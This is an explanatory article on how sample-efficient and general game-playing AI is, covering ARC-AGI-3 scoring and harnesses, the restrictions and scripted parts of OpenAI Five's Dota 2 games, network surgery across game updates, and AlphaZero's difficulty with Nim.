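At Generals.io's pace of half a second a turn, the agent played the equivalent of about 630 years. OpenAI Five played about seventy times as long, 45,000 years, but Dota 2 is much more complicated. A person with 10,000 hours of Generals.io would have played less than a five-hundredth as much as the agent.

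Straka and colleagues cut the computing needed for training by writing a simulator that runs entirely on the GPU. In a speed test with random moves, it reached 42.8 million turns a second on one chip. Because the simulator produces turns so quickly, the agent can discard most of them. It trains only on the quarter of its turns where the result of an action differed most from its prediction. In tests, this made the agent much stronger after 24 hours but had no clear effect on how much it learned per turn. The gain came from spending less time on updates and more on fresh games.

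Some human design choices also reduced the need for practice. Early in training, the two bases start a few squares apart, because a player moving at random almost never finds a distant base. Extra rewards for land and army size would have helped too. In a smaller experiment, they gave a lead of about 150 Elo points after one day of training, but only about 90 after two.

This approach depends on an exact simulator. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in theirs, and every square matched the real game on every turn. With a less exact simulator, an agent can do well in training and then fail at the real task. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) proposes an affordable physical platform for measuring the difference between simulation and reality in internet-connected devices.

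### Learning a new game in fewer moves than a person

Unlike people, all of these agents start each new game from nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test, which Chollet helped design, of how quickly a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The test has 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private. In each, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or sometimes clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that a newcomer can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

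Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games means this, and it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. A system that completes the level in a actions scores

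S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula from the official scoring program. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count as zero, and an extra cap stops fast play on easy levels from making up for unfinished ones. The final score is the average over all the games.

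This test comes closer than the others here to measuring sample efficiency in the usual sense, because it counts every action a newcomer takes, including exploratory ones. It does not count computation, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between actions without losing points, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model receives at each turn.

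The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the rest of the model's reasoning is lost between turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long tasks, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and compress the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how they tripled the scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

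The harness greatly affected Astra's score. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result at maximum effort. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, though, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

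On that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less action-efficient than people even once they could finish the games.

Reducing the number of actions took a lot of computing. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

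ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. There is also a risk that a developer trains a model, deliberately or not, on many similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. One model, for instance, used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Keeping the games private makes such training harder, but their format is public.

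Astra, like a person, also brings a great deal of earlier learning to each game, which the score doesn't include. Its result shows that a system with enough prior training can learn at least one kind of unfamiliar game in fewer actions than people need, which none of the champions of 2016 to 2019 was built to do. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning from random play has become as efficient as a person.

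## What was left out of the Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played

OpenAI Five spent its 45,000 years of play on a simplified Dota 2, and the version that beat the world champions could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Critics complained about the simplifications from the start, but they often conflated three things. OpenAI removed some parts of the game for both teams. It scripted others, so hand-written rules made those decisions instead of the learned policy. The agent's interface also gave it advantages, because it received the state of the game all at once as exact numbers, while a person has to find the same facts on a screen.

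One moment in a match in August 2018 involved all of these. A human player known as MoonMeander was about to kill one of the bots' heroes when a courier, a flying unit that carries items from the shop, brought the hero a healing salve. The hero used it instantly. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quotes MoonMeander as saying that no human could have done it. A team normally shares one courier, but OpenAI had changed the rules so that the hero had its own. A script flew the courier. The learned policy used the salve, but it was receiving the hero's exact health several times a second.

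Winning a game with parts removed is no evidence that the agent could have learned those parts. Where OpenAI scripted a decision, that part of the game remained, but people supplied the knowledge for it. An interface advantage also makes it unclear whether the agent won by playing better or by seeing more.

### From five heroes to seventeen

In June 2018, both teams had to play the same five heroes (Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich), so neither team chose its heroes. OpenAI lifted most of the other restrictions over the following ten months.

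| Matches | Heroes | Couriers per team | Also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, mostly amateur teams | The same five for both teams | Five, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, illusions and summoned units, the Scan ability, six items |
| 5 August 2018, the Benchmark | 18, chosen by the teams | Five, invulnerable | Illusions and summoned units, Scan, two items |
| 22–23 August 2018, The International | Line-ups set by a third party | One, killable | Illusions and summoned units, two items |
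| 13 April 2019, the final against OG | 17, chosen by the teams | One, killable | Three items and a rune that give a player several units to control |

Wards and Roshan were the most serious omissions in June. A Dota 2 team sees only the areas around its own units and buildings, so good players plant wards, small objects that reveal the ground around them, to spot an ambush or follow the other team's movements. Roshan is a monster that usually takes several heroes to kill, and it drops an item that revives its carrier once. Danny Paez, in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, compares this to having a sixth player for a moment. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* explains that the two are connected, because a team needs to see when its opponents are going for Roshan.

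In June, OpenAI conceded that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. By mid-July it had restored both, along with invisibility and four of the six items, and expanded the hero pool to 18. OpenAI said many commenters had expected this to take another year.

The agent did not always use restored parts of the game well. Early in training, the bots lost to Roshan every time and learned to stay away from it. Berner and colleagues therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in training games, from almost none up to the normal level, so that the bots sometimes won the fight and learned that it was worthwhile. The bots were worse with wards at first. The network used the same output to decide where to walk and where to put a ward, so it often dropped wards in the direction it was already heading. OpenAI (2018) describes splitting that output into two. At the Benchmark in August,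 PC Gamer still saw the bots put wards in useless places and let invisible opponents escape.

The last two items came back in the autumn, a refillable healing bottle in October and Divine Rapier in November. Divine Rapier is a very powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, and anyone can then pick it up. OpenAI Five learned to play with it. Rerun, the later agent, had the Rapier available from the start, but its skill began to fall and improved again only after OpenAI banned the item. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards too erratic to predict. They had added it to OpenAI Five only after the five heroes were sharing all their rewards equally.

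OpenAI never restored the items that let a player control several units. Berner and colleagues say they wanted to avoid the technical complexity. The players at the Benchmark had assumed that illusions, copies of a hero meant to confuse the enemy, would fool the bots. According to PC Gamer, they later learned that OpenAI had left the items out because a program might control many units at once with a precision no person could match. Both reasons may be true. One of the players, Merlini, thought the missing illusions helped the bots anyway, since they never had to guess which hero was real.

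### Couriers and the losses at The International

A hero who is low on health normally has to stop fighting and go back to recover. Each bot had its own invincible courier, so it could receive healing items continually and keep attacking. OpenAI says in *The International 2018* (2018) that the extra couriers led the bots to develop their signature high-pressure style, and that many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. In an earlier comment on the statistics site Dotabuff (2018), a player complained that invincible couriers removed tempo and strategy, because the bots could heal constantly and overpower their opponents.

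OpenAI began training with a single, killable courier a few days before The International. The bots then lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, after about 51 minutes, and to a team of Chinese stars after 45. Mike Cook, an AI researcher who built a program that designs video games (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Clickuorice Allsorts*), observed that the bots were less aggressive than before and went for Roshan twice, even giving up part of their base to do it. His observations appear in a thread that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, started after the first loss.

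OpenAI denied that removing the extra couriers caused the losses, and the match record in Berner and colleagues' paper partly supports this. On 9 August, when the bots still had the extra couriers and chose their own heroes, they had already lost two games out of three to Team Secret, a leading professional team. In October, with one courier, they beat another professional team, Lithium, in three games, two of them with the line-ups from The International. But Lithium was probably weaker than Team Secret, and the bots had only a few days in August to relearn a style built on constant healing, so the change may still have hurt their play that month.

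The Benchmark had flattered the bots in another way too, because there they chose their own heroes for the first two games.

### Choosing heroes

Before a normal game of Dota 2, the two teams take turns picking heroes. This draft matters because heroes have different jobs and some combinations work far better than others. OpenAI Five didn't learn to draft. It trained on randomly chosen line-ups, and one output of its network forecast the probability of winning. In the first frames, games differ in nearly nothing except which heroes are on each side, so the forecast at that point estimates how good the line-ups are.

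With a small pool, OpenAI could compute this forecast for every possible pair of teams. The number of line-ups is the number of ways to choose five heroes from the pool for one team and five from the remainder for the other:

17 heroes: C(17,5) × C(12,5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

117 heroes: C(117,5) × C(112,5) ≈ 2.2 × 10^16

Before each pick, the drafting program looked for the hero that would give the bots the best chance of winning if the opponents replied as well as possible. In the first game against OG, it rated the champions' opening pick as a mistake, and its estimate of the bots' chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%.

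At the Benchmark, the forecast after the first draft gave the bots a 95% chance of winning, although human observers thought the teams looked about even. The bots won in under 22 minutes. They also won the second game but lost the third, for which the audience had deliberately picked them a bad line-up. Before play began in that game, the forecast was 2.9%. The draft clearly mattered a great deal, but it may not account for the whole change, because the humans had two games to learn from by then.

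Checking every line-up would not be feasible with the full hero pool. A program that checked a million line-ups a second would get through the 4.9 million possible with 17 heroes in five seconds, but would need about 700 years for the 2.2 × 10^16 possible with the full pool. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) likewise thought the 17-hero draft was small enough to solve by brute force, while the full game would need a learned method. The small pool therefore made the game simpler to learn and let the bots draft by exhaustive calculation, where people use judgment.

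The forecasts reflected how well OpenAI Five could play each hero, which did not always match the hero's strength. For instance, OpenAI Five gave a low value to Earthshaker because it had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability that raises a wall. In the second Benchmark game, a well-placed Fissure blocked a bot's path, and the bot stood there until it died.

The full pool allows about 4.6 billion times as many line-ups as the small one, but it wouldn't make the game billions of times harder to learn, because players don't learn line-ups one at a time. A professional who has played 13,000 games has seen almost none of the 2.2 × 10^16 possible line-ups, but can handle a new one by knowing what each hero does and how heroes tend to combine. The full pool has only about seven times as many heroes. It has about fifty times as many pairs of heroes (6,786 instead of 136), which is a rough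 measure of how many interactions there are to learn. That is still a large increase, and some of the missing heroes are harder than average because they are built around controlling several units, which OpenAI Five couldn't do at all.

### Two tests of a larger pool

OpenAI tried larger hero pools twice, with results that seem to point in opposite directions.

| | Early-training test | Expansion of OpenAI Five |
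|---|---|---|
| Largest pool | 80 heroes | 25 heroes |
| Starting point | Random play | An agent already strong with 18 heroes |
| Measure | Time to reach a given skill, in games with only five of the heroes | Level among human players |
| Result | About 0.8 of the speed with 17 heroes | About the 95th percentile after several weeks |

Berner and colleagues infer from their early-training test that an agent with the larger pool could reach a level similar to OpenAI Five's with about 20% more training (strictly, 25% more at 0.8 times the speed), but they warn that the slowdown might get worse later. Eighty heroes allow about 85 million times as many line-ups as 17, so a slowdown this small is good evidence that the number of line-ups is the wrong measure of difficulty.

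Every agent, whatever pool of heroes it trained on, played its evaluation games with the same five heroes. Each of those heroes appeared about a fifth as often in the 80-hero training games as in the 17-hero ones. The agent trained on 80 heroes still reached a given skill level nearly as fast, which suggests that most of what it learned at that stage (moving, fighting, destroying towers) carried over from one hero to another. But the evaluation didn't measure how well it played the other 75 heroes.

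The expansion of OpenAI Five came closer to the question that critics were asking. OpenAI had seen very little slowdown in going from 5 heroes to 18 and expected the same from a further increase. After The International it trained for several weeks with pools of up to 25. The heroes reached a rating of about 5,000 on the game's own scale, better than about 95% of players but well below professionals. They were still improving, though too slowly to be ready for the final, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. (It had 17 heroes and not 18 because an update had changed one of them too much.)

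OpenAI had not investigated the cause, but it offered three possible explanations. The network might have been too small to hold what it needed to know about more heroes. The training games might have needed better matchmaking, or ways of choosing which heroes and opponents met. Or the new heroes might have needed more time to catch up, which OpenAI compared to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

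This last explanation fits both results. In the early-training test, every hero started from scratch, so badly played heroes faced each other. A hero added later had to learn against opponents with years of game time, and an agent that loses nearly every fight gets little information about which of its moves were better. The other two explanations also fit, since a network could have room for the basics of 80 heroes but not for expert play with 25. OpenAI called these issues "fundamentally solvable" but published no agent that had solved them.

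The Chinese company Tencent later got further in *Honor of Kings*, a similar but simpler game with a smaller map, fewer abilities per hero and shorter matches. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a pool of 40 heroes ("MOBA" is the name for this type of game). Tencent first trained several "teacher" networks, each on one fixed line-up of ten heroes, and used them to train a single "student" network, which then practiced with random line-ups from the whole pool. The networks therefore learn the basics of each hero against opponents at a similar level, which would address the catching-up problem if that was what held OpenAI back. For the draft, Tencent replaced the exhaustive calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, the selective method that AlphaGo used, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).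 The pool is more than twice the size of OpenAI Five's, but only about a third of the 113 heroes that the review counts in the full game.

### The decisions OpenAI scripted

When OpenAI Five beat OG, hand-written rules still made four kinds of decision:

- **Abilities.** Each hero can strengthen its abilities as the game goes on, and the bots followed a fixed order for each hero.
- **Purchases.** The bots kept a stock of healing and other consumable items until a set time in the game, and bought everything else from a fixed list.
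- **Inventory.** A hero can use only six of the items it carries. A rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in use.
- **The courier.** A simple program decided where it flew.

Item purchases matter most for judging the agent. Human players choose items according to their opponents and how the game is going, which is one of the main strategic decisions in Dota 2. OpenAI Five bought the same items for a given hero every time. The paper's acknowledgments credit Michael Cohen, known for his Dota 2 guides, for item builds. In training, OpenAI randomly varied the lists so that the bots would face opponents with different equipment, and it chose the substitutes from items that people usually buy for that hero. Berner and colleagues note that this was the system's only use of data from human games.

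OpenAI argues that the scripts held the agent back, since each decision given to the network raises the level it could eventually reach. It stopped removing scripts because the agent was already superhuman. This reasonably defends the result against OG, because a fixed list of purchases is a handicap against opponents who can adapt. But it leaves open whether training could have discovered good purchases by itself, which would have been a harder test of what scale can do.

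OpenAI describes only one transfer of this kind in detail. It involved buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to life at once. A script controlled buyback until December 2018. When OpenAI first gave the decision to the network, the network used buyback worse than the script had. Because both sides in the training games now misused it, the agent adapted its whole strategy to such games, and its skill fell. OpenAI undid the change and reintroduced it gradually, starting with a small share of training games, and the second attempt worked.

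### Rewards that people designed

The extra points that OpenAI added to the reward affected only training, so they did not restrict the game, but they put human knowledge of it into the agent. OpenAI set the values at the start of the project, based on its familiarity with Dota 2, and changed them only slightly afterwards. Winning was worth 5 points to every hero on the team. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks, an important building, was worth 6, and picking up the item that Roshan drops was worth 5. A hero lost 1 point for dying.

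It looks odd that a barracks should be worth more than the game, but a second rule corrects for this. Heroes grow so strong that the last part of a game produces most of the points, and to balance this OpenAI shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on:

reward at T minutes = listed reward × 0.6^(T/10)

After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 0.8 points, while winning was still worth 5. OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward so that the two sides could not both gain.

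Another setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, controlled how far the five heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own points + τ × the team's average

The parameter τ sets how much the five heroes share their rewards. At τ = 0 each hero plays for itself, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. OpenAI started with a low value, so that a hero could tell which of its own actions had earned rewards, and raised it to 1 during training. The commentator Blitz said the bots played like "five selfless players". They had to learn how to cooperate, but the engineers chose how much each bot would gain from it.

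In a small test, Berner and colleagues removed the extra points and rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. It reached 155 on the TrueSkill scale, well above their scripted bot but far below the version that beat OG. It learned much more slowly than with the full reward and played the opening of the game badly. Nobody knows how far it would have got with as much computing power as OpenAI Five.

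### What the agent saw, and how fast it reacted

The agent did not see a screen. It received about 20,000 numbers at each step in the 2018 version, and about 16,000 in the final one, through an interface that Valve, the game's developer, provides for writing bots. The numbers covered only what a human player was allowed to know, so the fog hid enemy units from the bots too. But a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to click on an enemy to check what it is carrying, while the agent received all of this information at every step. The Register pointed out that the bots could also calculate the exact range of an attack, which people have to estimate.

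The numbers the bots received as input sometimes left out things that a person can see. For a while they didn't include the areas where one hero's projectiles were raining down. The bots learned to leave these areas because their health was falling, but they didn't learn to avoid entering them. The bots may also have received information that a person can't see. OpenAI's list of changes for 18 August 2018, after the Benchmark, includes removing "cheating" observations (the quotation marks are OpenAI's).

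Reaction time drew the most complaints. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, and the agent received new information every fourth frame. In June 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman explained the average delay to The Register. An event happens, on average, one and a half frames before the agent next receives information, and the agent can respond one frame after that:

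(1.5 + 1) × 33 ms ≈ 80 ms

People need about 250 ms to react to something they see, even in a laboratory where they are waiting for it. In July, OpenAI raised the agent's delay to 200 ms. In the final version, the game kept running while the network chose an action, so the action arrived one step later. The total delay was between five and eight frames:

6.5 × 33.3 ms ≈ 217 ms

The change also made training more efficient, because the game and the network no longer had to wait for each other. The resulting delay is close to what other researchers considered fair at the time. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose developers delayed its reactions by an average of 230 ms, the average reaction time of professional players of that game.

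OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the longer delay changed how the bots played, and took this to mean that their strength lay in teamwork. But average reaction time doesn't capture the bots' whole advantage. Cook pointed out that within 200 ms each bot took in the entire visible game, including what a person would have to scroll or click to see. A person reacts in 250 ms only when looking at the right place. In a fight among ten heroes, a bot reacted equally fast to all of them.

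### How people judged the restrictions at the time

Some of the early criticism was soon out of date. In June 2018, Paez wrote that the bots had trained on "easy mode" and would never beat scheming human players without learning wards and Roshan. OpenAI added both within weeks, and the bots beat a team of former professionals in August. Anyone who took the missing parts as proof that the method could not handle them was wrong about every part that OpenAI tried to restore except the large hero pool.

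After the Benchmark, Vice called the pool of 18 heroes an enormous handicap on the game and wrote that people would probably call a human player with the same direct access to the game's data a cheat. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told Vice that the interface gave the bots no more information than a human gets, but that they knew it perfectly and instantly. He wanted them to play from the screen. He said researchers were using the artificial parts of games, such as points, as a crutch, though he thought the result showed that computers could handle some problems known to be very hard.

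OpenAI answered that its aim was to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing the screen for every training game would take thousands more GPUs. It also said that a fixed set of heroes is very different from a professional draft, but less different from the casual games that most people play. Berner and colleagues accept that the interface differs from a person's but don't think this makes the comparison with human players misleading. DeepMind's results offer some support, since AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with a camera-like view. It is unknown whether OpenAI Five would have kept its lead over professionals with such a view.

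By the 2019 final, criticism of the bots' reaction time had softened. Irpan thought they now looked like a player with extremely good mechanics, doing things that were very difficult but not impossible for a person. He was disappointed by the pool of 17 heroes, though mostly for a different reason from the critics of 2018. Go players had learned new moves from AlphaGo, and he had hoped Dota 2 players would similarly learn from OpenAI Five. With 100 heroes missing, nobody could tell whether a strategy that worked for the bots would work in the full game. He expected OpenAI not to expand the pool, because that would take much more computing and the final was its last planned public match.

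## What happened when the game or its rules changed

OpenAI chose which parts of Dota 2 to leave out, but it could not stop Valve, the game's developer, from releasing new versions that added items, altered heroes and changed the map. A human player reads the list of changes and carries on with the same skills. Whether a trained program can do this matters for the claim that scale brings general capability, because people use "general" in two senses. A general algorithm is a training method that works for many games, provided someone trains a new program for each one, while a general agent is a single trained program that copes with a new game without further training.

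When a game changes, the agent's programmers have three options. In zero-shot transfer, the agent plays the changed game with no further training. In continued training, it keeps its parameters and practises the changed game. In training from scratch, it starts again from random parameters. Only zero-shot transfer directly tests whether an agent is general, because further training mixes what the agent already knew with what it has just learned.

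### How OpenAI carried one network across the changes

OpenAI's Dota 2 project changed about every two weeks. Valve released versions 7.19, 7.20 and 7.21 of the game during the training run, while OpenAI restored parts of the game it had left out and kept altering the network and the training method. Training a new network to a high level took about two months, so OpenAI could not start over after each change. It instead edited the stored parameters and continued training, a procedure it called surgery.

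The main condition was that the edited network should at first do exactly what the old one did:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Here π is the old policy and π̂ the edited one. Suppose OpenAI wanted to add a unit to one layer of the network. Two existing units have the values 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by its weights, 2 and 1, and adds the results:

2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11

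The new unit gets random incoming weights, which might give it a value of 0.7, and an outgoing weight of zero:

2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 0.7 = 11

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it changes nothing in later layers and the agent plays as before. Training moves these weights away from zero if the unit turns out to be useful. Random outgoing weights would have added noise to the network, and the large corrections that followed would have destroyed learned behavior. Setting the incoming weights to zero as well would have made all the new units identical, and training could never have made them differ.

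The same trick let OpenAI add new inputs, such as timers for when neutral monsters would next appear. An agent with more inputs can't satisfy the condition as written, because its observations are different. OpenAI therefore applied the condition one step earlier, to the state of the game:

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

E is the program that turns the game state into numbers for the network, and Ê is the version with the extra numbers.

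OpenAI could not always change the network without altering its outputs. On 26 August 2018, three days after its losses at The International, it doubled the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, which increased the parameters from 44 million to 157 million. The memory feeds back into itself at every step, so random weights on the new units would disturb the old ones, while zero weights would leave the new units identical. OpenAI used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. Removing parts was even harder because it usually changes the outputs, so OpenAI kept some obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values.

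When the game changed, no edit to the network could guarantee the same quality of play. For a new version of Dota 2, OpenAI could switch the training games over directly, because the old policy played well enough to adapt. It preferred to phase in new actions and rules gradually, as it did with buyback on the second attempt, and slowed down if the agent's rating fell. After each surgery on the network, it ran the system for several hours with the learning rate at zero to let the training statistics settle. It also had to perform the same surgery on the old copies of the agent that served as opponents, because otherwise they would have played worse for the rest of the project.

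### What the agent kept, and what it lost

Berner and colleagues count over twenty successful surgeries in ten months, along with many failed attempts. The last major one moved the agent to Dota 2 version 7.21d, eight days before the match against OG. OpenAI believed that no reinforcement-learning agent had been carried through such a long series of changes before, and described doing this in other domains as an open challenge.

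Lich was one of the five heroes the bots started with in June 2018, but OpenAI removed him from the pool after version 7.20 changed his abilities significantly that December. The team had nearly four months before the final to retrain the agent on the new Lich, but presumably thought the time better spent elsewhere.

These results come from continued training. OpenAI published no test of how well the agent played a new version before practising on it, but the project's rating chart gives indirect evidence. Berner and colleagues rated every earlier copy of the agent under the final rules, which the older copies had never played under. The ratings turn upwards at around 600 petaflop/s-days, about when OpenAI moved to version 7.20 and let the network control buyback. Berner and colleagues think the unfamiliar rules contributed to this by lowering the older copies' ratings. If so, the agent played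 worse under changed rules it had not trained on.

OpenAI Five managed one kind of zero-shot transfer, to playing with human teammates, though the game itself had not changed. In training, copies of the same network had controlled every hero on a team. At an April 2019 event, people took over some of the heroes, and the bots cooperated with them without extra practice. OpenAI had considered such a match at The International but had assumed that it would need dedicated training. The evidence for good teamwork is mostly impressions, such as the commentator Sheever's remark that a bot had sacrificed its hero for hers.

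### Rerun

Berner and colleagues tested surgery using Rerun, the agent they trained from scratch on the final version. Its training began on 18 May 2019 and took two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 820±50 for OpenAI Five by the time OpenAI switched it off. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower skill. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it after showing that the final settings could reproduce the result.

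Surgery still saved a great deal of time. Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that the project would have taken 40 months if OpenAI had spent two months retraining after each of twenty changes, although in practice the team would have made fewer changes. But the network that had been through all the changes ended up weaker than one trained from scratch with less than a fifth of the computing.

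Surgery may not account for the whole gap. Rerun also had a simpler schedule of training settings, while the first run had included many experiments that the team later reversed. Rerun spent all its training on the final rules, while OpenAI Five had only 17 days with version 7.21 before OpenAI switched it off. To separate these causes, someone would have to give a network carried across the changes the same settings and the same time on the final version as Rerun, and nobody ran that comparison. Berner and colleagues leave the problem of continuing a long run without hurting its final performance to future research.

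A professional who has played a game through years of updates normally has an advantage over someone who started after the latest one, but OpenAI Five's extra practice on older versions gave it no visible advantage over Rerun.

### Separate networks for chess, and one network for many kinds of Go

AlphaZero is the standard example of a general algorithm, though DeepMind trained it separately for chess, shogi and Go. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues applied the same method to altered versions of chess, such as one without castling, to see what strong play would look like under rules without centuries of human study. AlphaZero suited this because it needs no human games, but they retrained it for each set of rules. A grandmaster told that castling is now illegal can immediately play well, if not perfectly.

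KataGo shows that the method doesn't require retraining for each board size or set of rules. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19 and under varying rules, including different numbers of compensation points, which White receives for moving second. The network takes the rules as input. It can handle different board sizes because its layers apply the same calculation at every point on the board, and global pooling averages over however many points there are.

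Training on varied versions of a game is a practical remedy for brittleness, but it covers only the changes that programmers foresee and include. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it randomized the health of the monster Roshan. To find out whether a network still plays well after other changes, researchers have to test it, as they have done with Atari programs by altering the games.

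### Nim, a simple game that the method learned badly

AlphaZero's algorithm is general, but its record covers only the games people have tried it on. In 2017, Joe Shipman proposed Nim as a test for programs that learn by playing themselves, in a message quoted in Mossakowski's *AI Challenge* (2017). In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Shipman wanted boards with dozens or hundreds of heaps, which he said people could still solve easily.

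People can solve them because mathematicians have known a complete winning rule since 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise some move makes every count even, and that move wins. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
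| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The eights and ones columns have odd counts. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even, so that is the winning move.

Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. They usually learn from partial clues. In Go, someone who sees three-quarters of the board can still make a decent guess about who is ahead, and a network can start from such guesses and refine them. With parity, one hidden digit can flip the answer, so the visible digits are useless without it. A network that has learned almost all of the rule therefore does no better than one that has learned none of it, and there is no gradual improvement for training to build on.

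Self-play makes this worse because AlphaZero's value network learns from the results of its own games, and early in training a player often wins from a position that perfect play would lose. Such errors mostly average out in Go, but in *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

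Zhou and Riis built their own version of AlphaZero and trained it on boards with five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They measured how often the policy network's highest-rated move was a winning one, and how often the value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
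| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | Well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | Smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | Almost the same as random |

The policy network's decline is better evidence than the value percentages, because most Nim positions are winning ones. On the five-heap board, only 384 of the 3,840 positions have an even count in every column, so a program that called every position a win would be right 90% of the time. On seven heaps, it would be right about 94% of the time. If Zhou and Riis weighted all positions equally, the 90% on five heaps only matches that program's score, and the 50% on seven heaps is well below it.

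Search did not always correct the network's mistakes. In one five-heap Nim position (1, 3, 5, 5 and 9), the only winning move removes seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to removing eight. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times, although fewer than 3,000 different positions can follow from that board. It followed the network's probabilities so closely that it barely explored other moves. In a six-heap position where the network gave its wrong move a lower probability, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

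On the starting board with seven heaps, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to every move, and four million simulations did not help. (Zhou and Riis list three winning moves for this board, but one of them should remove three counters from the heap of 9 and not seven.)

### Whether parity was to blame

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position and so don't have to find a general rule. With everything else the same, the tables reached about 80% accuracy, and the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. So self-play and search could find good moves, and the network was the weak part.

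In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This test is less informative than the lookup tables, because the new rules removed nearly all the difficulty along with the parity. An agent could follow the new strategy using almost no information about the board.

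The experiments were also small. The networks had a memory of 128 units, and the program trained on eight CPUs with at most 100 simulations per move. Zhou and Riis say they did not try every setting or type of network, and they don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. Nobody knows how well it would play Nim with the 5,000 chips DeepMind used for chess.

There is some evidence from a larger program, Leela Chess Zero, a public project modelled on AlphaZero but with a bigger network. Zhou and Riis gave it a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, and its policy network gave the highest probability, 50.4%, to a losing move. The search corrected the mistake almost immediately. In a position from a game against Stockfish, however, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions. This failure shows the same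 danger of a search relying on a mistaken network, though it didn't involve parity.

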